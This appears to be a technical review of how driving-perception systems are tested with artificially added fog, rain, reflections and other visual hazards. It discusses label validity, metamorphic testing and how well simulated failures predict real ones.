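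Liu and colleagues, working outside NVIDIA, tested the company's Cosmos-Transfer2.5, which alters existing videos, alongside their own system, AutoWeather4D. They used both to add rain, snow, fog and night to 120 recordings from Waymo's public dataset, then ran a vehicle detector on the results and measured how well its boxes overlapped the true ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Cosmos-Transfer2.5 scored 0.913 and AutoWeather4D 0.915.

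The nearly equal scores are weak evidence of which system makes better test images. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a detector's boxes get worse when realistic fog hides a car, as well as when an edit distorts it. An editor that adds hardly any fog would therefore score well. They also found that Cosmos-Transfer2.5 often kept the hard shadows of a sunny day in its bad-weather videos. Such a shadow can confuse a lane detector, and the tester might then blame the rain. The developers of a competing system made this comparison, but the shadows are visible in the images they published.

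### Driving tests with generated images

Baresi and colleagues let driving systems steer by generated images. The original images were rendered frames from the Udacity simulator's simple test track, not photographs. At each moment, a program changed the simulator's picture, the driving system chose a steering angle from the result, and the simulator moved the car. The simulator's own physics decided whether the car had left the road, whereas a learned world model may get the movement of cars wrong and produce false collisions.

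One study compared InstructPix2Pix, inpainting that kept the road unchanged, and the same inpainting followed by a ControlNet pass over the whole image. An automatic check compared the shape of the road before and after each edit. It rejected about 48 percent of the InstructPix2Pix edits, less than 1 percent of the inpainted ones, and 12 percent of those with the extra pass. The low rate for inpainting is expected because the method copies the road from the original.

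People also judged whether the road had stayed the same. Of the 87 pairs of images on which they agreed, the check had accepted 51, and the road had changed in three of those. The paper reports this as a 3 percent error, counting all 87 pairs. The error is about 6 percent among the 51 accepted pairs, which are the ones a tester would use.

The diffusion models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, and successive frames could differ greatly, so the team trained 27 smaller networks to imitate the edits, one for each combination of method and condition. These were CycleGAN networks, the type that Tremblay and colleagues used to make streets look wet. They took 12 milliseconds per image and produced more consistent frames.

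Four lane-keeping systems drove in nine conditions with each of the three methods, for 108 runs in total. The team sorted the conditions by how much their images differed from the systems' training images. The table shows total collisions and lane departures, added up from the published counts.

| Method | Sunny, summer, afternoon | Autumn, desert, winter | Dust storm, forest, night | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
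| InstructPix2Pix | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with extra pass | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

The generated images led to 600 failures, compared with 31 under the simulator's own weather and lighting conditions. But 411 of the 600 came from InstructPix2Pix, whose images people rated the least realistic, while the method with the most realistic images produced the fewest failures. Baresi and colleagues say that unrealistic images may have misled the driving systems.

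The first column is a useful control, although the team did not intend it as one. Its sunny, summer and afternoon images contain no obvious hazard, yet the systems failed on them 69 times. An unfamiliar style or artefacts in the images probably caused most of these failures. A tester who used only the dust storm images would have attributed similar failures to the dust.

The 69 failures cannot simply be subtracted from the rest, because larger edits may cause worse artefacts. InstructPix2Pix's dust storm, forest and night images were much further from the training images than its sunny ones, while the inpainted images were all about equally far from them. The experiment does not show whether InstructPix2Pix caused more failures because it damaged the images more or because it put dust and darkness on the road, which inpainting does not do.

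The tests also covered few visual hazards. Baresi and colleagues left out rain and snow because these make the road slippery, which might change the correct steering. Of the nine conditions, only the dust storm and night are clearly hazards for a camera.

A smaller experiment tested InterFuser, a system that uses three cameras and lidar, in the CARLA simulator. InterFuser ran no red lights and hit no vehicles with the original images, but ran 25 red lights and had three collisions with the altered ones. The automatic check now covered traffic lights, vehicles, signs and pedestrians as well as the road, but it compared only their positions in the picture. It could therefore accept an image in which an edit had made a red lamp look grey or green, and some of the 25 violations may have come from such changes.

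Baresi and colleagues do not report confirming any of these failures on real images or a real road. They retrained the four lane-keeping systems with generated images added to the original training data. In the simulator's own weather and lighting, the retrained systems made 35 percent fewer errors on average, and up to 82 percent fewer in fog. This suggests that the generated images contain useful information about difficult conditions. However, the simulator's fog is also artificial, and the extra training itself may have helped.

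*AUTHENTICATION* (2025) guides a diffusion model towards images that make object detectors fail. The prompts describe scenes with fog, glaring sun, reflections or dust storms around a white car, a lorry or a drone. Like other searches for failures, this method can also find failures caused by errors in the generated image, so each one needs a check against a real image of the same hazard.

So far, researchers have used real bad-weather images mainly to test models trained on generated ones. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* describes a network that labels every pixel of a street scene and was trained without real bad-weather images. On ACDC's bad-weather images, the regions it predicted overlapped the correct ones by 78.6 percent on average, close to the 78.8 percent of SoMA, a leading method. Liu and colleagues saw a much smaller gain when they trained another network with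 images from AutoWeather4D. The network's score on ACDC rose by about 1 percent to 49.8 percent, an improvement they call marginal.

None of these scores shows whether a detector misses the same objects in generated and real fog. ACDC's matched clear-weather images would allow a rough comparison, since *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* already describes turning them into bad-weather images. A tester could run the same detector on the generated fog images and on real fog images from the same spots. The traffic would differ, so fixed objects such as signs and traffic lights would give the fairest comparison.

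## Is the correct answer still known once the hazard has been added?

To count failures on artificial images, a tester needs the correct answer for each image. Testers usually reuse the labels from the clear original photograph, assuming that fog or snow doesn't change what is in the street. But the added hazard may have hidden a labelled pedestrian, shifted the pedestrian's image slightly to one side or added a reflection that looks like a second pedestrian. Software engineers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of determining the correct output for a new input.

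Suppose a photograph shows a pedestrian 60 metres away who is 100 brightness levels darker than the airlight. A tester adds fog with an extinction of 0.06 per metre, the densest level in FogDrive. By the fog equation, 2.7 percent of the contrast remains, so the pedestrian now differs from the fog by about 3 of the 255 levels. The detector finds nobody, and the test program counts a miss because the label file still contains the box from the clear photograph.

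This may not be fair. The pedestrian is beyond the visibility limit in this fog under the 5 percent convention, which puts it at 50 metres, but within it under the 2 percent convention, which puts it at 65 metres. A detector may do better than either threshold suggests. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the pedestrian covers about 240 pixels. If each pixel has a noise of 1 level, their average has a noise of less than 0.1 levels, so a difference of 3 levels is measurable, at least in even fog. At 150 metres, however, the difference is only about a hundredth of a level. After rounding, the pictures with and without the pedestrian are practically the same, and no detector could tell them apart.

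Labels can also become wrong when an edit moves an object. For example, a generative edit might redraw a distant pedestrian who is 8 pixels wide and shift the figure 4 pixels sideways. A perfect box around the new figure would overlap the old box by only a third of the two boxes' combined area. A common scoring rule requires at least half, so it would count the correct answer as both a miss and a false alarm.

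### Possible, relevant and correctly labelled

Disputes about whether a test image is valid often mix three questions: whether a camera could have taken the picture, whether the system has to cope with such conditions, and whether the labels are still correct. The table gives the answers for a system meant to drive in rain and in fog with at least 100 metres of visibility, but not in snow.

| Test image | Physically possible | Inside the design domain | Old labels still right |
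|---|---|---|---|
| Wet road reflecting a pole that does not exist | no | yes | yes |
| Accurately rendered snowfall, pedestrian nearby | yes | no | yes |
| Generated rain that has erased a cyclist | yes | yes | no |
| Fog with 120 m visibility, pedestrian at 40 m | yes | yes | yes |

A missed person is clear evidence of a fault only in the last image. The snow image can still show whether the system detects that it has left its operational design domain. The fog in the opening example, which is too dense for normal driving, can also show this for this system.

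Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label that belongs to the task. They distinguish validity from realism, since a heavily edited picture of a dog may look wrong but still clearly show an animal. They also explain that invalid inputs are a worse problem for neural networks than for ordinary software, because a square-root function can reject a negative number, but a network that classifies animals will return an animal label even for a picture of a car.

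*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes a survey in which people judge separately whether the original label still fits an image and how realistic the image is. They can also answer that they are unsure, and a high share of unsure answers suggests that the images may make no sense even to people. Such a survey cannot determine whether an image lies inside the design domain, because that depends on the system rather than the picture.

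### Labels from a renderer

In a rendered scene, the program stores the position of every object, and adding a hazard doesn't change those positions. The labels are therefore exact about what is in the scene, but they don't necessarily record what is visible. A renderer can easily detect that a wall hides a pedestrian, because the wall is the first solid surface along the line of sight. In fog, the pedestrian is still the first solid surface, so the label can mark the pedestrian as fully visible even if no measurable light from the pedestrian reaches the camera.

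A tester can measure visibility by rendering the scene twice, with and without a pedestrian, and comparing the pixels that the pedestrian should cover. If the two versions differ by less than the noise in the average of those pixels, the pedestrian is effectively invisible. This works for fog, glare, blur and drops on the lens, as long as the simulated camera has realistic noise. The second rendering doubles the computation. The method rarely works with photographs, because the tester would need the same picture without the pedestrian.

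### Relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing checks how two outputs relate, so it does not need a complete set of correct answers. A tester may not know the sine of 0.7, for example, but can check that the program returns the same number with the opposite sign for −0.7. For a driving system, the simplest relation is that the steering angle should stay about the same when the weather changes, because fog does not change the shape of the road.

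*DeepTest* (2017) applied this idea to three neural networks that steer from camera images. The team added fog and rain with image-editing filters and accepted a steering angle if

(θ_correct − θ_altered)² ≤ λ · MSE

where θ_correct is the recorded angle, θ_altered is the network's answer on the altered image and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the originals. The tester chooses λ. The rule actually compares the answer with an inherited label, not with the network's own answer on the clear image, so it is a label with a tolerance.

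The number of failures depends heavily on the tolerance. Angles are scaled so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, the largest angle in the dataset. The tolerances in the table are calculated from the published error of one network, Chauffeur, which is 0.06. The failure counts are totals for all three networks.

| λ | Tolerated error for Chauffeur | Failures in fog | Failures in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
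| 1 | 6° | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 14° | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 19° | 2,801 | 63 |

A tester could therefore report either 6,133 or 63 failures in rain with the same networks and images. At the middle setting, the team inspected the 6,339 failures from all the alterations and judged 130 to be false alarms, including 34 in fog and 23 in rain. That rate is low, but the team calls the inspection subjective. The team also judged whether the steering was safe, not whether the image was a fair test. If a filter had hidden the road completely, a dangerous steering angle would still have counted as a genuine failure.

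In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that the filters' fog looked like smoke mixed into a dimmed photograph and the rain like a set of lines. They argued that such images make it hard to tell a flaw in the network from a flaw in the test. They trained a generative model on frames from two YouTube videos, one of heavy snow and one of hard rain, and used it to add snow or rain to recordings of sunny drives. They then compared each network's answer on the altered frame with its answer on the original.

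More realistic-looking weather did not remove the ambiguity. In rain, the network Autumn changed its steering by more than 10 degrees in 5,279 frames, and in all of them the change exceeded 40 degrees. Another network, Rwightman, exceeded 10 degrees in 656 frames and 40 degrees in none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. But Autumn first calculates how the picture moves from one frame to the next, and the generative model altered each frame separately. Flicker between frames may have disturbed that calculation, in which case the test itself caused many of the failures.

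The relation also has to suit the output. Steering should stay the same in fog, but the car should slow down. A car that keeps its clear-weather speed at a visibility of 50 metres would pass a test for unchanged behaviour but be dangerous. A better relation for speed is that the car should never drive faster as the fog thickens. A tester can check this without knowing the right speed for any image, although a car that drives very slowly in all weather would also pass.

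### What people can still see

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, use human eyesight to limit how much an image may be altered. A change that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the vision system's either. They chose eight alterations with the help of CV-HAZOP, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness. About 2,000 people decided whether images showed a car after seeing each one for a fifth of a second.

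Visual change measures the strength of an alteration. It is 1 minus an estimate of how much of the original's visible information remains. The team sorted the images by visual change and looked for the point at which people became significantly less accurate than on the originals. For frost, that point was 0.84. Below it, a vision system should be at least as accurate as on the clear images.

None of the 13 image classifiers the team tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence, but the test was almost impossible for some of them to pass. ResNet50 scored 99.5 percent on the original images and 99.1 percent with added noise. Given the reported uncertainty, it would have had to score about 1 percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the originals, but a perfect score would have been only half a point higher. The result is more convincing for a second set of classifiers,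 trained on small, low-resolution pictures, whose scores fell by between 0.8 and 8 points.

A limit for the whole image is also a poor guide to a single pedestrian. The 240 pixels in the opening example are about 0.01 percent of a two-megapixel picture, so they hardly affect its visual change. An image can stay well within the human limit even after its only pedestrian has disappeared. The limits also depend on the pictures, and the one for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on the low-resolution set. Hu and colleagues warn against reusing a limit for a different kind of image. They did not test fog or the detection of pedestrians, so a tester would have to repeat the experiment with street scenes and ask people about individual objects.

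A camera can record more than people can see. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) found that no network matched people over the full range of alterations, but a few did slightly better than people at particular strengths of alteration. The human limit is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement, but a miss beyond it may still have been avoidable.

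### Automatic validity checkers

Having people check every image is expensive, so some testers use a neural network to filter out invalid ones. The network learns to compress and rebuild the images that the system under test was trained on. If it rebuilds a new image badly, that image is probably unlike the training data, and the filter rejects it.

Riccio and Tonella compared the judgments of two such checkers, DAIV and SelfOracle, with those of 220 people. The images came from five test generators and were made to fool classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects. The checkers accepted 84 percent of the images and agreed with people 78 percent of the time on average. In some cases they disagreed with people much more often, both by accepting images that people rejected and by rejecting images that people accepted, as these examples show.

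| Images | Valid according to people | DAIV | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits with altered pixels | 81% | 35% | 35% |
| House numbers redrawn in black and white | 61% | 0% | 1% |
| Pictures of pizza from one generative model | 60% | 100% | 100% |

People could read a digit on a slightly grey background, but the checkers rejected most of these images because they had been trained only on black backgrounds. On the varied photographs of everyday objects, the checkers had learned to reconstruct almost anything, including patches of texture that people found meaningless.

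Wrongly rejecting images and wrongly accepting them both matter for visual hazards. A checker trained on clear weather may reject good images of fog because they are unfamiliar, although that unfamiliarity is the reason for testing with them. It might also accept a picture of nothing but smooth fog, because the picture contains little detail to rebuild.

The checkers also don't verify the label. The house-number images all started from a 5, but on average only 38 percent of those that people considered valid still showed a 5. For the generator Sinvad, the share was 9 percent, although people accepted 90 percent of its images as house numbers. If an altered 5 looks like a 1 and the classifier outputs 1, the test counts a correct answer as a failure.

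These figures probably make the images look clearer than they were. Two people judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded any on which the two judges disagreed, including about a quarter to a third of the house-number images. In a series of increasingly foggy images, people would disagree on the ones near the limit of visibility, where a detector's behaviour is most interesting.

Testers can also restrict the generator. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) reports that keeping generated digits closer to typical ones raised the share that people accepted from 44 to 80 percent, though the trial was small, with two assessors. Restricting the generator can also weaken the hazard. A street in a snowstorm is not typical, so a generator held close to typical streets may produce too little snow.

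### Leaving objects out, or counting them in part

Testers can also mark the doubtful parts of an image as ignore regions, where neither hits nor misses count. This prevents unfair failures, but it can make a detector appear to improve as the hazard gets worse. Suppose a street has ten pedestrians. In light fog, the detector finds eight, a recall of 80 percent. In dense fog, it finds four, but the tester ignores the other six as invisible, so recall rises to 100 percent. Testers should therefore score the same objects at every severity, or at least publish how many they left out at each level.

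In ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues label even the regions that nobody could recognise from the bad-weather photograph alone, and mark those regions in a separate mask. A tester can use the labels and the mask together, for example to check whether a network is less confident where the picture contains too little information.

A yes-or-no mask still needs a cutoff, which is hard to choose even in ordinary photographs. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) gives each possible pedestrian a probability of being one. The dataset's original labels missed between 42 and 683 pedestrians, depending on the minimum size and probability required to count as one.

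Probabilities can also be used directly as graded labels. If three out of ten people see the pedestrian in the fog, the label could be 0.3, and missing the pedestrian would count as 0.3 of a full miss. This suits a severity series better than a sudden switch from "visible" to "ignored". But missing a pedestrian then counts for less as the fog thickens, even though the danger to the pedestrian does not shrink.

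### Reporting lost visibility

There is a good case for keeping invisible people in the labels of a safety test, because a car can hit a pedestrian whom no camera could see. At 80 km/h on a wet road, a car needs about 72 metres to stop. If the pedestrian in the opening example is standing in its lane 60 metres ahead and the label file omits them, the test would score a fatal situation as a success.

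Keeping an object's bounding box after adding the hazard can require a detector to find something the image no longer shows, which it could do only by guessing. It is better to require the system to report how far it can see, so that the car can slow down. At about 65 km/h, the car can stop within 50 metres. The alleged defect in Tesla's system also includes late recognition of poor visibility.

The tester then needs two labels for each pedestrian, one for presence and one for visibility. Using both labels changes how the tester judges the same output.

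| System's output | Pedestrian visible in the image | Pedestrian not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the pedestrian | correct | not supported by the image |
| Reports only poor visibility | missed, but the car can slow down | correct |
| Reports neither | failure | failure |

Annotators should use everything available, including the clear original, to establish presence, but only the system's input to establish visibility. In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), reviewers follow the second rule, judging whether an image contains enough evidence from the same images the model receives, without boxes or scene annotations. The benchmark drops ambiguous cases if the reviewers cannot defend either answer. This keeps its labels clean, but a severity series needs those cases because they lie where a system should begin to report trouble.

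Artificial fog suits this kind of test because the tester knows its density. If a system reports 200 metres of visibility in fog that limits it to 50 metres, the report is wrong, whatever objects are in the scene. The test must also include clear images, or a system that always reports poor visibility would pass.

For other hazards, the system has to report which part of the view it has lost, not only that the scene is degraded. A single drop on the lens, for example, can hide one pedestrian and leave the rest of the street sharp. Darkness is harder still, because an unlit pedestrian in a dark coat may look the same as an empty stretch of dark road. Fog is itself visible in the image, but in the dark the system has to infer from the low light that it could be missing someone.

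### Reflections and ghosts

Some hazards add things to the picture instead of hiding what is already there. CV-HAZOP covers these cases with the guide word "where else", for example when light reaches the sensor from an unexpected direction. The labels from the clear photograph have no boxes for a pedestrian's reflection in a wet road or shop window, or for a lens ghost that looks like a red light.

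If a detector reports a pedestrian's reflection in a shop window as a person, it has recognised a real person but put them in the wrong place. For a driving system this should count as a false alarm, because the car might brake or swerve for someone who is not there. Suppose a street has four pedestrians and the detector reports all four plus two reflections. Recall is 100 percent, but precision is 67 percent. Marking the window as an ignore region would hide the two false alarms.

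A renderer that follows light rays can label reflections separately. If a ray from the camera bounces off a window before it reaches a pedestrian, the program can label that pixel as a reflection. The tester can then distinguish a detector that mistakes reflections for people from one that reports people in random texture. Ghosts can be labelled too if the program draws each one separately and records its position.

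Without such labels, a metamorphic relation can identify possible errors. Wetting the road should not increase the number of people in the scene, so any additional box should be checked. The extra box is not always an error, because light reflected from the wet road may reveal a pedestrian whom the detector missed when the road was dry. Comparing the box with the known positions of the real pedestrians shows whether it is an error.

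This comparison is less reliable for generated images, because the image generator may have added a new person on the pavement. Correctly detecting that person is then counted as a false alarm, because the old labels don't include them, and the error can only be found by looking at the new image.

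## How can one tell whether an artificial image reproduces a real failure?

With reliable labels, a tester can count a detector's failures in artificial fog and compare them with its failures in real fog. The table lists several ways the two can agree, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of agreement | What the tester compares | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Looks real | people's ratings of the pictures | details that people overlook but a detector uses |
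| Same pixel statistics | brightness, contrast, noise or texture | where in the picture the hazard hides something |
| Same average loss | recall or mAP with and without the hazard | which objects the detector misses |
| Same ranking | the order of several systems from best to worst | how much each system loses, and on which objects |
| Same misses | the result for each object | why the detector misses it |
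| Same reasons | the parts of the image that the system relied on | – |

Haghighi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Review of the Learning-based Camera and Lidar Simulation Methods*, divide methods for validating simulated sensors into qualitative ones, in which people look at the output, and quantitative ones, which use mathematical measures. Both can overlook what matters to a detector. For example, the learned rain of Tremblay and colleagues received high ratings for realism even though it contained invented objects. Pixel statistics can also miss errors, since a wrong distance estimate can hide one pedestrian in fog and expose another while hardly changing the picture's average brightness and contrast.

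Models can rank in almost the same order on simulated and real examples even when their scores differ. *FailBench* (2026) tests models that judge whether a robot has completed its task. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both kinds of example (correlation 0.95), but their scores were more spread out on the real ones (standard deviation about 0.12, compared with 0.09). The simulation was good enough for choosing the best model, but it understated how much worse the others were.

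### Sixty misses in each kind of fog

Suppose a tester has pictures of the same 200 pedestrians in real fog and in computed fog, and a detector misses 60 of them in each, for a recall of 70 percent. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, about 60 × 60 / 200 = 18 pedestrians would be in both by chance. If the actual overlap is 20, the computed fog reproduces the recall exactly but is almost useless for predicting which pedestrians the detector misses in real fog.

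Cohen's kappa expresses this as a single number:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pedestrians with the same result in both kinds of fog, and p_e is the share expected by chance. The detector misses 20 pedestrians in both and finds 100 in both, so p_o is 0.60. p_e is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, so kappa is 0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The number missed in both would have to reach about 24 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

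A larger overlap can also mislead, because some pedestrians are hard to detect in any fog. Suppose 50 of the 200 are far away, and in each kind of fog the detector misses 45 of these and 15 of the 150 closer ones. Even if the misses within each group were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 45 × 45 / 50 + 15 × 15 / 150 = 42. This exceeds 18 only because the detector has more trouble with distant people. Testers should therefore compare pedestrians of similar distance, size and contrast, and leave out those whom the detector misses in clear air.

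Even a perfect simulation would not reach an overlap of 60, because near the limit of visibility a slightly different pose or noise pattern can change the detector's output. Comparing the detector's misses on two real recordings of the same scene in equally dense fog would show how much overlap is achievable. If the recordings shared 45 misses, 45 would be the target for the artificial images.

### Missing an object for the same reason

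Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, try to measure whether a vision system uses the same evidence in a real image and its artificial counterpart. Their program gradually alters each image, as little as possible, until the system's output shifts by a set amount. The pixels that change most form a map of what the output depends on, and the program compares the maps for the two images. A related method, *C-DFF* (2026), sorts this evidence by object type. Its paper warns that badly aligned image pairs exaggerate the difference.

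Safaei and colleagues used 96 street photographs from KITTI and matching images from Virtual KITTI 2, a rendered copy of the same drives. Ten image generators each produced an artificial version of every photograph. Three vision systems processed the results, one estimating the steering angle, one marking the drivable area and one marking the lane lines. In 426 of the 2,880 cases (15 percent), the artificial image ranked high on appearance and on agreement of the outputs, but the evidence maps differed more than in most other cases. On 60 further pairs, agreement of the outputs was almost unrelated to the distance between the maps (correlations between −0.07 and −0.02).

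The figure of 426 is hard to interpret because the ranks are relative. Even in a set of excellent images, some would rank high on one measure and low on the other. The outputs also agreed poorly, with agreement on lane lines averaging 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the generator trained without special guidance. A second way of making the maps gave inconsistent rankings of the generators for steering and lane lines. The study gives good reason to check the evidence as well as the output, but it included no weather or other visual hazards, so it does not show how often computed fog causes a failure for the wrong reason.

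When the hazard is known, a tester can check a suspected cause of the failure more directly. If a detector seems to miss a pedestrian because fog has removed the contrast, the tester can restore the pedestrian's contrast in both the real and the artificial picture. If the detector then finds the person only in the artificial picture, something else contributed to the real failure.

### Matching the scene and the severity

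To compare results object by object, the tester needs real and artificial images of the same scene. One way to get them is to record a real drive and replay it in a simulator. In *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut drove a small robot car between red and green cones while motion-capture cameras tracked its position. They built a 3D model of the room, put virtual cones at the measured positions and moved a simulated camera along the recorded path.

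Even this careful replay did not align the images perfectly, and small errors affect the comparison. The team made simulated versions of the drive that differed only in the camera's pose, typically by about 1 degree and 1 centimetre. The detector's results for individual cones differed noticeably between these versions, although the quality of the simulation was the same. In a cone-by-cone comparison with reality, such differences would make the simulator look less accurate than it is.

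Elmquist and colleagues therefore compare groups of cones in similar surroundings. For each cone, the program cuts a patch of 120 by 120 pixels from the map of labelled boxes. It then collects the real and simulated cones whose patches overlap with this one by at least 80 percent. Each cone's score is the overlap between its true box and the detector's box. The program compares the two groups of scores using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the scores in one group must shift to match those in the other. For example, if three real cones score 0, 0.8 and 0.9 and three simulated ones score 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, the distance is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.17.

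The method doesn't need matched pairs, and it shows how much of the real data the simulation covers. When the team compared parts of the real and simulated drives, only about half of the cones had a counterpart in similar surroundings. The team also compared real images with other real images to see how much scores vary without simulation. For a detector trained on real images, the difference between real and simulated images was about as small as that between two sets of real images. For a detector trained on simulated images, it was much larger. A simulator good enough for testing one detector may therefore be unsuitable for another.

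Comparing groups cannot show whether the detector misses the same individuals in real and artificial images. If the 200 pedestrians formed one group and each scored 1 if found and 0 if missed, the distance between real and computed fog would be zero regardless of how many of the same pedestrians were missed in both. For visual hazards, pedestrians should at least be grouped by factors relevant to the hazard, such as their distance, the colour of their clothes or their position relative to the sun.

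The severity has to match too, and the tester should set it from a measurement of the real hazard, not adjust it until the detector's score matches. Suppose recall falls to 70 percent at a visibility of 80 metres in real fog, but doesn't fall that far in computed fog until visibility drops to 50 metres. A tester who sets the computed fog to 50 metres will reproduce the 70 percent recall but miss that the computed fog is easier than real fog at the same visibility. Comparing recall over the whole range of visibility would reveal the error.

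Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) report in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* that tuning the generator strengthened the correlation between safety-critical errors on artificial and real data.

### Subtracting the clear-weather gap

A detector may do worse on rendered streets than on real ones even in perfect weather. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes the gap between artificial and real images to differences in the objects' appearance, the environment, the sensor, the background and the composition of the scene. A tester has to measure four scores to isolate the effect of the hazard. The table shows invented recall values for two simulators.

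| Images | Clear | Fog | Loss from fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Simulator A | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Simulator B | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

Simulator B matches the real score in fog exactly, but only because two errors cancel out. Its streets are too hard and its fog is too easy. Simulator A looks worse, although its fog does as much damage as real fog. The error in the hazard's effect is

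(S_clear − S_fog) − (R_clear − R_fog)

where S is the score on simulated images and R the score on real ones. This gives 0 for simulator A and −10 points for simulator B.

The subtraction is valid only if the gap is the same in fog as in clear weather. It may not be, for example if fog hides the simulator's unrealistic textures. A useful second check is to compare the share of clear-weather recall that remains in fog, which is 78 percent for the real images, 75 percent for simulator A and 88 percent for simulator B.

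The comparison also combines the sampling errors of four scores. If each recall in the table came from a separate set of 200 pedestrians, the 95 percent margin on simulator B's error would be about 11 points, so even a 10-point error could be due to chance. Using the same pedestrians in all four versions usually narrows the margin. Counting one pedestrian who appears in 50 consecutive video frames as 50 pedestrians makes the margin look narrower than it is.

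Adding fog to a real photograph avoids most of the problem, because the clear version is real. Some of the problem remains if the photograph in real fog was taken on another day, with different traffic and exposure.

### What rankings of many systems show

Most large studies compare how systems rank on artificial and real images, which requires many systems. A correlation of 0.75 among 10 systems has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.94, while with 30 systems the interval is 0.53 to 0.87. UnrealStereo's correlations came from only five algorithms. Several versions of one network provide less information than the same number of unrelated systems.

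In 2020, the outlook for artificial images seemed poor. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 programs that name the main object in a photograph, under 213 conditions. Programs that are more accurate on ordinary test images also tend to be more accurate on difficult ones. To remove this effect, the team calculated each program's effective robustness:

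ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is a program's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the difficult test, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy that ordinary programs with the same acc₁ achieve on the difficult test. If ordinary programs that score 80 percent on the standard test usually score 70 percent on the difficult one, a program that scores 80 percent on the standard test and 72 percent on the difficult one has an effective robustness of 2 points.

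Effective robustness to artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur and computed fog, correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness to ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. Training that helped against the corruptions therefore seldom helped with new photographs. However, ImageNetV2 was not designed to test any visual hazard, so this result is weak evidence about whether failures in computed fog predict failures in real fog.

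Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, found that the choice of artificial corruptions affects how well a benchmark predicts robustness on natural images. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, mainly by whether training on one protects against another. Collections with three corruptions from each of the six groups had an average correlation of 0.75 with five sets of natural images, compared with 0.67 for collections with three corruptions from each of two groups. Two older benchmarks scored 0.65 and 0.70. The improvement is useful but modest, and on ImageNetV2 the older benchmarks predicted better, scoring 0.86 and 0.92 compared with 0.79.

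These correlations with ImageNetV2 are far higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found. Laugros and colleagues measured the plain drop in accuracy, without correcting for the trend among ordinary programs, and used a different and much smaller set of 21 programs. The contrast suggests that a correlation can depend strongly on the measure and on the choice of programs.

More recent work tests street scenes rather than single objects. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel, all trained on Cityscapes. They compared the models' average scores on 15 artificial corruptions with their scores on ACDC's real bad-weather images and found a correlation of 0.76. They conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models. *SemSegBench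 & DetecBench* (2025) draws the same conclusion from a similar analysis and adds that researchers need not photograph the real conditions.

That claim goes further than the evidence. Neither analysis subtracts the models' clear-weather scores, so the correlation may largely arise because some models perform better in all conditions. Agnihotri and colleagues used the middle of five severity levels because the lowest is too weak and the highest too strong, not because it matched the weather in ACDC. The correlations for individual conditions ranged from 0.27 to 0.87. Artificial corruptions can therefore help with a first selection of models, but they do not replace tests on real bad-weather images.

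### One small car, four kinds of test

Comparing a complete driving system in simulation and reality also shows whether a perception error leads to a crash. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a small model car on indoor tracks in four ways. In pure simulation, both the car and its sensor data were simulated. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car moved but received simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the real car received real sensor data with simulated objects added. The fourth test used no simulation.

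One driving system was a neural network that steered directly from camera images. The other used lidar to find obstacles and then planned a path around them. Neither failed in an easy scenario with obstacles on straight stretches. The table shows the failed runs in a harder scenario, with obstacles on and just after a bend, and in an unfamiliar room.

| System and scenario | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real |
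|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Including the easy scenario, the camera system failed in 5 of 13 simulated runs and 3 of 13 real ones. The simulated failures all happened at the bend and the real ones all happened in the unfamiliar room, so the simulation produced only false alarms and missed every real failure. Comparing the totals alone would hide this mismatch and make the simulation look just slightly too pessimistic.

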